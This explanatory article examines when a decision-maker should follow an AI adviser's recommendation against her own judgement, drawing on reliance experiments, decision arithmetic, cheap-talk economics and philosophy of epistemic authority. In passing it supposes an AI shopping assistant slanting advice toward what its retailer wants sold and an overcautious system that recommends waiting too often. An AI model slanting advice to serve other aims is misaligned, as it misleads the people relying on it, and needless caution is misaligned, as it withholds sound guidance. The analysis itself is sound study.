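# Deferring to AI advice against one's own judgement

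## What it means to defer to an adviser

Deferring to an adviser means acting on the adviser's view when it conflicts with one's own, because it is the adviser's view. Suppose a company director plans to launch a product in March, and an AI system she asks to review the plan recommends that she wait. If she still thinks March is right but postpones the launch because the system advised it, she defers. Whether she ought to depends mostly on which of the two is more likely to be right when they disagree. Philosophers have studied that question by argument, psychologists through experiments with human advisers, and computer scientists through experiments with AI.

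The director is the principal, the person who has the authority to decide and who answers for the result. The AI system is the adviser, which recommends but does not decide. The director's independent judgement is what she thought before she read the recommendation, including how sure she was. A director who has spent a year on the March date should give the same advice less weight than one who picked the date by glancing at a calendar.

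### What deference is not

Suppose the recommendation includes a warning that the product's safety certificate will not arrive until April. The director calls the testing laboratory, confirms this, and drops the March date. She has changed her mind without deferring, because she would have done the same if a trainee had pointed it out. She defers only if she finds the argument weak or cannot assess it, still leans towards March, and waits anyway because she thinks the system forecasts such things better than she does.

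In practice the two mix, since she may check one reason out of five and take the other four on trust. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) consider two ways a person may respond to a language model, the kind of text-producing AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. One person agrees with the model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation. Another follows the recommendation without accepting the argument. The paper leaves open whether either has relied on the model. On the definition above, only the second person defers.

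Deferring to advice is different from delegating a decision. If the director let the system set the date itself, she would have no advice to follow or reject. Researchers differ on whether reliance includes delegation. Ibrahim and colleagues count undue delegation as a kind of over-reliance, as do Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) in *Show me the evidence*. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, found that all the main accounts of reliance assume a person who keeps control and remains responsible for the final decision. This narrower usage is clearer because deciding what to hand over is separate from deciding whom to believe, and a principal who has handed over the decision no longer has to decide whom to believe.

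Nor does the director defer when she asks which customs code applies to her product and copies the answer into a form. She had no opinion to give up. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make this exact by defining reliance as a conditional probability:

Pr (final choice = AI's choice, given that AI's choice ≠ person's own choice)

Deference is defined only for cases in which the person's own choice differs from the adviser's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) similarly argues that researchers cannot infer reliance from a case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The definition also assumes that the person can form a view of each case and looks at the advice before she decides.

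Trust is an attitude, whereas deference is something a person does. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A director with ten minutes before a board meeting may follow a system she distrusts. Questionnaires are therefore a weak substitute for observing decisions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chat interface with a dashboard for industrial tasks, reports "intended reliance", the participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks. This is evidence about their attitude, and only indirectly about what they do.

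### Two errors from one rule

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. If the director is choosing between March and waiting, and her adviser disagrees with her, exactly one of them is right. She over-relies if she drops a good plan for bad advice, and under-relies if she keeps a bad plan against good advice. She makes no error if she drops a bad plan or keeps a good one.

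The same person, following one rule, can both accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Suppose the director does what the system recommends whenever it sounds sure, and takes the other option whenever it hedges. Over a hundred decisions, each between two options, the system is right in 70 and sounds sure in 70, but how sure it sounds is unrelated to whether it is right. On average, she will follow 49 right recommendations and 21 wrong ones, and reject 21 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same figures for anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts 70% of the recommendations of a system that is 70% accurate.

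| Rule | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Right decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Follow when it sounds sure | 21 | 21 | 58 |
| Never follow | 0 | 70 | 30 |

If she follows the advice more often, she reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, and following it less often does the reverse. To reduce both, she has to get better at recognising which recommendations are wrong. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports the same trade-off in experiments. An AI acting as devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether or not it was accurate, while an AI that simply gave recommendations had the opposite effect. An AI acting as analyst, which supported the decision less directly, reduced both errors, but only when it performed poorly.

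Both terms depend on how the decision turned out, which is a little unfair to a principal who may have had excellent grounds for following advice that turned out badly. Guo and colleagues object that the usual count treats all such cases alike. How much she gave up by following the system depends on how much more likely her own judgement was to be right. By their test, a person over-relies if she sides with the AI in disagreements more often than a fully rational decision-maker with the same information would.

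Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance differently, as accepting a larger share of recommendations than the share that is correct. By that standard, the director with the tone rule neither over-relies nor under-relies, since she accepts 70% of the recommendations from a system that is 70% accurate. Yet she still follows wrong advice in 21 of every 100 cases. A finding that people "over-rely on AI" therefore depends on what the researchers counted as over-reliance.

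### Weight of advice and switch rate

Most experiments on advice use a design called the judge-advisor system, in which the participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision both before and after the advice.

Where the answer is a number, researchers compute the weight of advice:

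weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the director expects to sell 200 units in the first week, the AI system forecasts 300, and she settles on 230. The weight is (230 − 200) ÷ (300 − 200) = 0.3, meaning she moved three tenths of the way from her estimate to the forecast. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the forecast, and 1 would mean she adopted it. The weight is below 0 if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined if the forecast equals her own estimate, because the formula would divide by zero.

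The 0.3 alone doesn't show whether she was wise to move her estimate. Moving it cuts her error from 90 to 60 if the company sells 290 units, but doubles her error from 10 to 20 if the company sells 210.

When the decision is between options, such as March or later, the usual measure is the switch rate, which is how often participants adopt the advice when their first answer differed from it. If the director and the system differ in 10 of 40 decisions and she switches in six of them, her switch rate is 60%. Some experimenters also report plain agreement, the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Hers is 36 out of 40, or 90%, which overstates her deference because in 30 of those cases she had reached the same answer by herself.

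A principal can have a high switch rate and still decide well. If the adviser is right in nine disagreements out of ten, a principal who switches every time makes nine good decisions and one bad one. Her accuracy depends on which advice she takes. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person who accepts seven. If she accepts exactly the right ones and overrides the rest, all ten decisions are correct. Each wrong recommendation she accepts takes the place of a right one, so she gets two decisions wrong. With one, two or three such mistakes, her accuracy falls to 80%, 60% or 40%, although she still accepts 70% of the recommendations. Similarly, a person who gets 70% of decisions correct may have accepted anything from 40% of the recommendations to all of them.

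Researchers have therefore added two narrower measures, which Raees and Papangelis found in roughly half of the experiments they reviewed. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

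Calculating either figure requires knowing the correct answer, as an experimenter does. The director will see how her launch goes but not how it would have gone on the other date, so she won't know which date was better.

### Accuracy compared with what?

Suppose the director gets 60% of her launch decisions right alone and 66% with the system's advice. The advice helped, but if the system alone would have been right 70% of the time, she would have gained another four percentage points by always following it.

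Comparing a person's advised score with the adviser's own score can also mislead. Another director is right 75% of the time without help and 71% of the time with advice from a system that is right in 65% of cases. With advice she is still more accurate than the system, but she would have done better not asking. Guo and colleagues therefore use the better of the two scores, person alone or AI alone, as their baseline. Only a result above that baseline shows that the combination is worth having. They note that in many studies people with AI advice did worse than the AI would have done alone.

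The double comparison also resolves an apparent contradiction. When a person with advice beats her own unaided score but loses to the AI, she seems to under-rely, since following the AI more often would have raised her score. Yet decision-by-decision analyses of such results found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance. Guo and colleagues explain this by dividing the loss into parts. The first director scored 66%. Suppose an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the director's answer and the system's, and always picks the more promising answer, would score 80%, but only 77% if required to side with the AI exactly as often as the director does.

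The director loses three points, from 80 to 77, by following the system too often or too seldom, and another eleven, from 77 to 66, by following it on the wrong occasions. Telling her to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would address only the smaller loss. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the two judgements could add, which here is the ten points from 70 to 80, so they would report losses of 0.3 and 1.1.

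The better an adviser is, the less room a person has to improve on its advice. By the formula of Schoeffer and colleagues, to beat a system that is right 70% of the time, she must accept more than 40% of its recommendations. If the system is right 90% of the time, she must accept more than 80% and choose her few rejections well.

### Why AI advisers make the question pressing

Almost all of this would also hold for a human consultant, but a language model will advise on launch dates, contract law and a child's fever at any hour, a range that a human consultant does not usually cover. A principal can therefore receive advice that conflicts with her own judgement many times a day, often on subjects where she has no record of the model's past performance. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this breadth can create the illusion that a model is competent at everything.

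Language models produce fluent text, which is easy to read and understand whether or not it is true. Warren and colleagues note that people increasingly use these models for everyday decisions, and cite evidence that fluent, persuasive text can lead people to accept wrong answers. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), good decisions depend not only on the model's accuracy but also on whether users can tell when to rely on its output and when to override it, and the kind of help that is effective varies by task.

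Conversation also makes deference harder to observe. A director who has discussed the launch with a chatbot from the beginning has no independent first answer to compare with her final one. The exchange may have included arguments for both sides, some of the model's advice may have been right, and it may have shaped how she framed the choice. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by outcome, so that a person over-relies if she relies on the model and does not achieve what she wanted. This would extend the idea to open-ended tasks, but it would also count a director as over-relying if she took good advice and had bad luck. Asking people for a first answer has a drawback too, because they may stick to it, as Schoeffer and colleagues note.

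Standard experiments also tend to leave out the option of investigating further before deciding. After trial sessions for a study in which 208 people checked factual claims with an AI system's help, Warren and colleagues replaced the choice between "true" and "false" with a choice between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The director can likewise keep the March date open for another week and check whether the system's reasons for waiting are sound.

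## When following the adviser gives the better decision

If the director cannot check the system's reasons before her deadline, she has to go by who is more likely to be right. Suppose, generously, that she knows this from past launches. Alone she picks the better of two dates 70% of the time, and the system picks it 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that she is wrong equally often whether the system is right or wrong. A hundred such decisions would then divide like this:

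| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Director right | 56 | 14 |
| Director wrong | 24 | 6 |

They disagree in 38 cases, and the system is right in 24 of those, or 63%. In general, if the principal is right with probability p and the adviser with probability q, then

Pr (adviser right, given that they disagree) = q(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

So she should follow the system, which would give her 80 right decisions in a hundred instead of 70. A principal who wants the most right decisions has to start from the odds, though some philosophers deny that odds alone should settle such a disagreement. When she and the system disagree, however, she should expect it to be right 63% of the time rather than 80%, because most of its successes come in cases where she would have chosen the same date anyway.

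The director and the system may well make the same mistakes, for instance because both rely on the same flawed market survey. The formula then fails, but the more accurate party is still right in more of their disagreements. Let x be the number of cases in which both are right. The system alone is right in 80 − x cases and the director alone in 70 − x, so the system is always ten ahead. When they share more errors, they disagree less often, but each disagreement is a better reason to follow the system because it is more likely to be right. If x is 65 instead of 56, they disagree 20 times and the system is right in 15 of them, or 75%. If x is 50, the lowest possible figure, they disagree 50 times and the system is right in 30, or 60%.

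### Accuracy on this kind of case

The 70% and 80% are averages over many launches, but the director is deciding about one. Suppose the product is a new version of something she has sold for a decade, and she is right about 90% of launches like this, while the system is still right about 80%. In 100 such launches, only the system would be right in 8 and only she would be right in 18. The system would be right in just 31% of their disagreements, so she should keep her March date.

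If the 90% is only how sure the director feels, its value depends on her calibration, which is how closely her confidence matches how often she is right. If she is right in only 70% of the cases where she feels 90% sure, the first table applies and she should follow the system. The system's record needs the same scrutiny, because a figure of 80% from grocery launches may mean little for medical devices. If the system reports 95% confidence this time, and its reports are well calibrated, it would be right in 68% of disagreements even if the director really is right 90% of the time.

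### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose launching in March would cost the company 10 if she should have waited, and waiting would cost it 2 if March was right. If P is the probability that March is right, launching costs 10 × (1 − P) on average and waiting costs 2 × P. Launching costs less on average only if P is above 10 ÷ 12, or about 83%.

This can mean the director should wait even when she is the better judge. Suppose she is right 90% of the time and the system 80%. If she favours March and the system recommends waiting, the probability that March is right is 18 ÷ 26, or 69%. Launching would cost 3.1 on average and waiting 1.4, so she should wait, even though she still thinks, with good reason, that March is more likely to be right.

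The same threshold can justify rejecting advice from a better judge. If the director is right 70% of the time and favours waiting, while a system that is right 80% of the time recommends launching in March, March is 63% likely to be right, which is below the threshold. The system would have to be right about 92% of the time before she should launch on its advice against her own view.

A recommendation may already take these costs into account. Suppose the system recommends waiting whenever it estimates a less than 83% chance that March is right. At 80%, it will recommend waiting even though its estimate supports the director's view of the facts. She would be wrong to treat the recommendation as evidence that March is probably a mistake. She would do better to ask for the system's probability and apply the costs herself.

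### What the arithmetic assumes

The two accuracy figures are enough to work out who is right in more of the disagreements overall. Calculating the probability for one particular disagreement, such as the 69% above, also requires assuming that the errors are independent, that March and waiting were equally likely to be right before anyone looked at the plan, and that each party is right equally often whichever option is better.

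Suppose instead that waiting has proved right for three out of four comparable products, so the odds start at 3 to 1 against March. The director favours March and is right nine times in ten, which multiplies the March side by nine. The system favours waiting and is right four times in five, which multiplies the other side by four. The odds are now 12 to 9 against March, which gives March a 43% chance of being right. The director should therefore follow the system, although she is the better judge, even if both mistakes would be equally bad. If her 90% already reflects the record of comparable products, she should leave out the starting odds, since she would otherwise count that record twice.

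Advisers can also be overcautious, in which case their advice deserves the most weight when they recommend the bolder option. Suppose a cautious system recommends waiting in 95% of the cases where waiting is right, but recommends March in only 65% of the cases where March is right. If the two kinds of case are equally common, it is right 80% of the time overall. When it recommends waiting to a director who is right 70% of the time and favours March, it is right only 54% of the time. When it recommends March and she favours waiting, it is right 85% of the time, which is above even the 83% threshold.

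### When to average two estimates

If the answer is a number, the director can also choose a number between her estimate and the adviser's. In the earlier sales example, she expected 200 units in the first week and the system forecast 300, so the average is 250. If the company sells 240, her estimate is off by 40 and the system's by 60, but the average is off by only 10 because one estimate was too low and the other too high, so the errors partly cancel. If the company sells 320, both estimates are too low, by 120 and 20, and the average is off by 70, the mean of the two errors.

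The error of the average is therefore never larger than the mean of the two errors, which is the error she could expect if she picked an estimate by tossing a coin. It is smaller whenever the truth lies between the two estimates. The average beats the closer estimate only when the truth lies in the middle half of the gap, here between 225 and 275. With a true value of 320, she would have done better to adopt the system's forecast, but she had no way of knowing that beforehand.

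Over many forecasts, the result depends on how large each party's errors usually are and how far they move together. Let s be the director's typical error and t the system's, each measured as the square root of the average squared error, and let r be the correlation between their errors. If neither party tends to guess too high or too low overall, the average of the two estimates has a mean squared error of

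(s² + t² + 2rst) ÷ 4

If the director's typical error is 60, the system's is 40 and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 36, lower than either of theirs. The average beats the better forecaster as long as the other's typical error is less than 1.73 times as large. With a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 1.30. The director's typical error is 1.5 times the system's, so in that case she should no longer use a plain average.

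She can improve on the plain average by giving the more accurate forecast more weight. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight of advice is s² ÷ (s² + t²), which here is 0.69. That weight moves her estimate from 200 to 269 and lowers her typical error to 33. The weight of 0.3 from the earlier example would leave her typical error at 44, which is worse than adopting the system's forecast. The best weight rises with the correlation between the errors. When the correlation reaches two thirds, the best weight is 1 and her own estimate adds nothing.

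Experiments are needed to find out whether people do average their own judgement with the adviser's. Some decisions don't allow averaging. For example, if a March launch catches the spring season and a June launch catches the summer season, a launch in late April may miss both.

### Private information and cheap tests

The director may have information that the system lacks. Suppose her largest distributor has told her in confidence that it will fill its shelves in April. She thinks such a warning is three times as likely if March is the right date as it is if waiting is right. In the first example, the director was right 70% of the time and favoured March, while the system was right 80% of the time and recommended waiting, so the odds were 24 to 14 for waiting. The warning triples the March side, which changes the odds to 42 to 24 for March, or a 64% chance that March is right.

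She can use the warning to overrule the system only if it is new to both of them. If it was why she favoured March, it is already part of her 70%, and she can't count it again. If she is free to share it, the easiest course is to add it to the question and see whether the recommendation changes. If the system still recommends waiting, she can no longer overrule it because it lacked that information.

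She may also be able to buy information. For the 90% director with costs of 10 and 2, March is 69% likely to be right and waiting costs 1.38 on average. Suppose a trial sale in one city would point to the right date 90% of the time. A result in favour of March would raise the probability to 95%, and she would launch. A result against it would lower the probability to 20%, and she would wait. Her expected loss would fall to 0.45, so the trial is worth running if it costs less than about 0.9, including the cost of any delay.

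A trial that pointed to the right date only 65% of the time would not change her decision. Even a result in favour of March would raise the probability to only 81%, below the 83% she needs, so she would wait whatever the trial showed. Before paying for a test or delaying a week, she should ask which result would change her decision.

### An adviser with different aims

So far we have assumed that the adviser is trying to get the answer right. But a consultant whose contract ends on launch day has a reason to recommend a later launch, and a retailer's shopping assistant may favour whatever the retailer most wants to sell. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the principal, wants a somewhat different outcome and can send any message without penalty. It shows that such an adviser will in effect reveal only which of several ranges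 the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof and supplies a sound one, so the theorem still holds.

Wolitzky (2024) sets out the simplest version in *Lecture 4*, and it fits the director well. Suppose the best launch date is equally likely to fall on any day in a 100-day window. The consultant knows the date but wants to launch ten days after it. The director's loss is the square of the distance between the actual launch date and the best one, and the consultant's loss is the square of the distance between the actual date and the one he wants. As a fraction of the window, the consultant's bias is 0.1.

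Without advice she picks day 50, and her expected loss is 1 ÷ 12, or 0.083. She would like the consultant to name the exact date, but no exact date he named would be credible. If she believed him, he would name a date ten days too late, and if she subtracted ten days to correct for that, he would add twenty.

However, he can credibly report whether the best date falls before or after day 30. She then picks the middle of the range he reports, which is day 15 for "before" and day 65 for "after". If the best date is exactly day 30, he wants day 40, which is 25 days from both of her choices, so he has no preference between them. If the best date is earlier, he prefers day 15, and if it is later, he prefers day 65, so he has no reason to lie. The two ranges have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, and her expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12, or 0.031.

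If she lets him decide instead, he launches ten days late every time. Her loss is then 0.1², or 0.010, provided he can launch after the window ends when he wants to. That is less than she loses when she keeps the final say, because his advice must then be vague.

Keeping the final decision hurts her because she cannot commit to following the advice. If the consultant named day 60, she would want to launch on day 50, and he knows it. As Wolitzky points out, delegation removes this difficulty because the adviser no longer has to consider how the principal will respond to his message. If she could bind herself to launch on whatever day he named, she would do as well as under delegation. People who are known to defer consistently can therefore get better advice than people who judge each recommendation afresh.

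### When the bias is larger or unknown

The advantage of delegation disappears if the adviser's aims are too far from the principal's. The same model gives these expected losses:

| Adviser's bias | Deciding uninformed | Deciding after advice | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

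When the consultant's bias is 0.25 or more, no informative message is credible, so the advice is worthless. Delegation still helps a little until the bias reaches about 0.289, where its square equals 1/12. Above that, she should ignore the consultant and guess.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal should prefer delegating a decision to asking for advice unless the conflict of aims is large relative to her uncertainty. If the director's own research has narrowed the window from 100 days to 30, the consultant's ten-day bias is a third of the window. She would then do better to pick the middle day herself, because her research has left her with less to lose by ignoring him.

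Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than fully delegating the decision, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An adviser who faces a veto has reason to propose what the principal will accept, which may differ from what the adviser knows to be best. Dessein also identifies cases in which the principal should hand the decision to an intermediary.

Uncertainty about the bias makes delegation riskier, because the loss grows with the square of the bias. A consultant who would certainly launch 25 days late gives the director a loss of 0.0625, which is still better than guessing. If he is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 50 days, the average bias is still 25 days, but her expected loss is 0.125 and she should not delegate to him. She may still learn something useful by asking him. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe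 a result by Morgan and Stocken for a principal who is unsure of her adviser's bias. In some equilibria, an adviser who shares her aims can reveal the truth exactly when it is low enough, which for the director means an early date. A consultant who wanted a late launch would have little reason to name an early date, so the report is easier to believe.

### Getting more out of a biased adviser

A principal can sometimes get good advice by asking a different question. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who cares only about making a sale. The buyer will take at most one, and only if it is worth more to her than buying nothing. The buyer learns nothing from a claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If each product's value and the value of not buying are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, hearing which is better raises the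 chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both sides gain. Similarly, the director may learn little by asking a software salesman whether to buy, but a lot by asking which of his two packages better suits her company.

The director could also consult two advisers separately. If there is a launch date that both would hate, she can follow their advice when they agree and choose that date when they don't. Each adviser then has a reason to tell the truth as long as the other does. Wolitzky concedes that this isn't necessarily realistic. The director would also need some belief about the launch that made the hated date sensible for her, because otherwise neither adviser would believe she would choose it.

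An unreliable channel can also help. Blume and colleagues showed that, in the model with the 100-day window, a small chance of a message being replaced at random can improve the outcome at almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson, in which the adviser sends a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations and the pigeon arrives half the time. If it arrives, the principal knows the situation. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, so she learns less from its absence. The adviser may then be willing to communicate where he would not have used a perfectly reliable messenger.

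All of this assumes a fairly simple problem, in which the director knows what to do once she knows the truth. *Efficient Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2023) studies problems with many possible actions and much that is unknown. It identifies an equilibrium in which the principal takes exactly the action that the adviser would have chosen with full authority. This outcome is efficient, unlike the one that vague advice produces in the simpler model, but the principal gains no control over it by keeping the final say.

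### Who does the finding out

Aims also affect how hard each party works to learn about the options. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. An informed principal picks the project she prefers. An uninformed principal approves whatever her subordinate proposes, because some of the projects are so bad that choosing without information would be worse. A director who has to approve thirty plans in an afternoon, for example, has formal authority over all of them but little real authority, because she has time to study only a few.

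Let E be the probability that she is informed, e the probability that he is, and α the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from the project he prefers. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, her expected share of that profit is

E + (1 − E)eα if she keeps the decision, and eα + (1 − e)E if she delegates it.

With E at 0.5, e at 0.4 and α at 0.8, she gets 0.66 by keeping the decision and 0.62 by delegating it. If delegating doesn't change how hard either of them works, she can never gain from it, because who has authority matters only when both are informed and she would have chosen differently. But a subordinate she cannot overrule has more reason to investigate. If delegation raises e to 0.7 and she lets E fall to 0.4, she gets 0.68 and does less work.

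This is an argument for delegating to people who work harder when they expect their advice to be followed. It gives the director no reason to hand the decision to a program that would compute the same forecast whether or not anyone followed it.

The principal should also keep decisions she is already well informed about. Aghion and Tirole note that once E is at least as large as α, a principal who delegated would prefer her subordinate to know nothing, because he would then take her suggestion. In that case she might as well decide for herself. If their aims are far enough apart, he may also withhold information that would help her investigate, because his own proposal goes through more often when she finds out less.

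Their model also allows a middle course, in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval but the principal can stop him at some loss to herself. She stops him only when she discovers that she would lose more from his choice than from stopping him. He has more reason to investigate than if he needed her approval first, but less than if she could never overrule him.

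## Whether an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons

Suppose the director accepts that the system picks launch dates better than she does. She still has her own reasons for choosing March, such as the spring season and a rumour that a competitor is close behind. She could add the recommendation to these reasons, give it a lot of weight, and see which date has the most support. Philosophers call this the total-evidence view. Or she could let the recommendation replace her reasons, which they call preemption.

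Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in a 2012 book. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) restates her thesis that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason to believe it, and that this reason replaces one's other reasons instead of joining them. For Zagzebski, an authority is someone whom a person conscientiously judges more likely than herself to reach the truth. A person can replace a reason without forgetting it. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is late, but she doesn't weigh her hurry against the law.

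### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for preemption comes from Raz. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) quotes it before arguing against it. Suppose the director knows only that the system makes fewer mistakes than she does. She makes up her own mind about each launch, and when the system disagrees, she adds some weight to its side. She then makes mistakes at the system's rate when the added weight changes her decision, and at her own higher rate when it doesn't. She therefore matches the system only if she defers to it every time.

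In the earlier example, she is right in 70 launches out of 100 and the system in 80, and they disagree in 38. If the added weight changes her mind in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, she gets 75 right. If she defers in all of them, she gets 80. Zagzebski also cites experiments with a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green in about 75% of trials and are right only 62.5% of the time on average.

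Lackey answers that this shows at most that the director should always do what the system recommends. She could still weigh her own reasons but give the recommendation so much weight that it always decides the matter, and she would still get 80 right. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that this works when she is choosing between two answers but not when she is estimating a probability. If she gives her own reasons any weight, they will move her estimate at least slightly away from the system's figure.

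Lackey also argues that, rather than always giving way, the director would do better to follow the system except when she knows, or is certain, that it is wrong. Hexsel objects that laypeople seldom have such knowledge and are often certain of things that are false. Exceptions help only if the director is right in more than half of them, and she is right in only 37% of her disagreements with the system overall. If she feels certain in ten of the 38 disagreements, she ends up with 82 right decisions if she is right in six of those ten, but 78 if she is right in only four.

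Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks Raz's argument can't establish it for beliefs. Raz's example was whether to sell some shares, where not deciding has the same result as deciding not to sell. With a belief, one can also suspend judgement. If the director adopts all the system's verdicts, she holds 100 beliefs about launch dates, 20 of them false. If she suspends judgement whenever its verdict differs from her own, she holds 62, only 6 of them false.

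Zagzebski replies that the authority can also judge a question unsettled, and that how often to suspend judgement depends on how much one minds being wrong compared with missing a truth. But a system that hasn't been given the director's view can't take her disagreement into account. So Keren's point still applies to what the director should believe, but it doesn't settle what she should do. She has to choose a date either way, and she can act on the recommendation without believing it.

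### Evidence the authority has already used

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann builds on earlier work with Jan Constantin to give an argument that doesn't depend on track records. An expert has usually considered the evidence a layperson has, and has weighed it better. If the layperson weighs that evidence again alongside the expert's verdict, her conclusion will differ slightly from the verdict, and the difference will probably be a mistake. She may, for instance, have counted the same evidence twice. Grundmann compares her reasons to the look of an object under a red lamp. Once a reliable colleague has mentioned the lamp, the fact that the object looks red is no longer evidence of its colour, however vivid the red.

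Grundmann says the argument fails if she has reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the verdict rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that the evidence rationally permits more than one answer. He considers such cases unusual.

Critics think experts miss things more often than that. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński had calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, although nothing suggests that the instructor had considered his calculations.

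Constantin and Grundmann reply that an expert has no authority over a question that a layperson can answer by an equally good method. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees none, she may trust her eyes. Jäger objects that, by this reasoning, the astronomer would also lose his authority if she looked up and saw the comet.

Katherine Dormandy, as Jäger reports, objects that if the system also recommends March, the director's own reasons for March should make her more confident than the recommendation alone would. The earlier figures support this objection if the director's and the system's errors are independent. The system is then right 80% of the time overall but 90% of the time when the director agrees with it, so she would lose information by ignoring her own view.

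However, her view may add nothing if the system has already used what she knows. Suppose that over 300 launches, both are right in 200, only the system is right in 40, only the director is right in 10, and neither is right in 50. Their records are still 80% and 70%. But the system is now right in 80% of the cases where they agree (200 of 250) and in 80% of those where they disagree (40 of 50). Once she has its answer, her own gives her no further information, so preemption is right in this case.

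This can change the decision. Suppose she favours waiting and the system recommends March. If their errors are independent, March is 63% likely to be right, as before, but if the system's verdict replaces her view, it is 80% likely. If launching too early means a loss of 10 and waiting needlessly a loss of 3, she should launch only when March is at least 77% likely to be right, so she should wait in the first case and launch in the second. In a case like hers, the philosophical dispute is largely a factual question about what the adviser has already taken into account.

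### Bad authorities and lost grounds

Preemption can also keep people deferring to a bad authority. Lackey imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her evidence on the subject, she has no grounds left to reject it. And people who grew up in a cult will judge its leaders trustworthy by standards that the leaders taught them.

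Zagzebski answers that one can stop recognising an authority, as a patient should if her doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey points out that to see that the prescription is absurd, the patient must compare it with what she already knows about pills, and preemption rules out that weighing. Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski can't use the discarded reasons in this way. In his version, preemption removes only reasons within the expert's field, so the patient may still rely on other doctors' disagreement or on a contradiction in what her own doctor says. Jäger responds that in a thoroughly corrupt community these checks may be missing too.

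Lackey's later article, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, discusses experts who exploit people's trust. One of her cases is a doctor who sexually abuses patients and assures them that the procedure is standard. Hexsel replies that preemption requires a patient to adopt what the doctor believes, and this doctor is lying. Once the abuse has begun, she has plenty of reason to think so. The reply is fair but limited, because a patient who hears the assurance beforehand has only the doctor's words to go by.

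A principal who gives up her own reasons may also find it hard to get them back. If the director defers for three years and then discovers that the system is unreliable, she has no view of her own to return to. Lackey warns that she will probably also have stopped gathering evidence. In reply to a related worry, Grundmann says that the old reasons stay in the person's mind and she is only barred from using them, but three-year-old knowledge of a market is of limited use. Jäger adds that good teachers want pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, not to swap them for the teacher's verdict.

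### Lange's four conditions

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that these objections are stronger against AI systems than against human experts. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record and opaque workings has already considered whatever they know. AI systems can also shape what people read without their noticing, and these systems don't hesitate as a struggling expert might. A system that returns only a verdict gives the user no reasons to replace the ones she abandons. Lange presents no experiments to support this argument. It applies better to a program that labels X-rays than to a language model, which can hedge and will give reasons on request, though those reasons may be poor.

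His proposal is to defer by default to a system with an established advantage in its domain, but to withhold or revisit deference if

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain;
- evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

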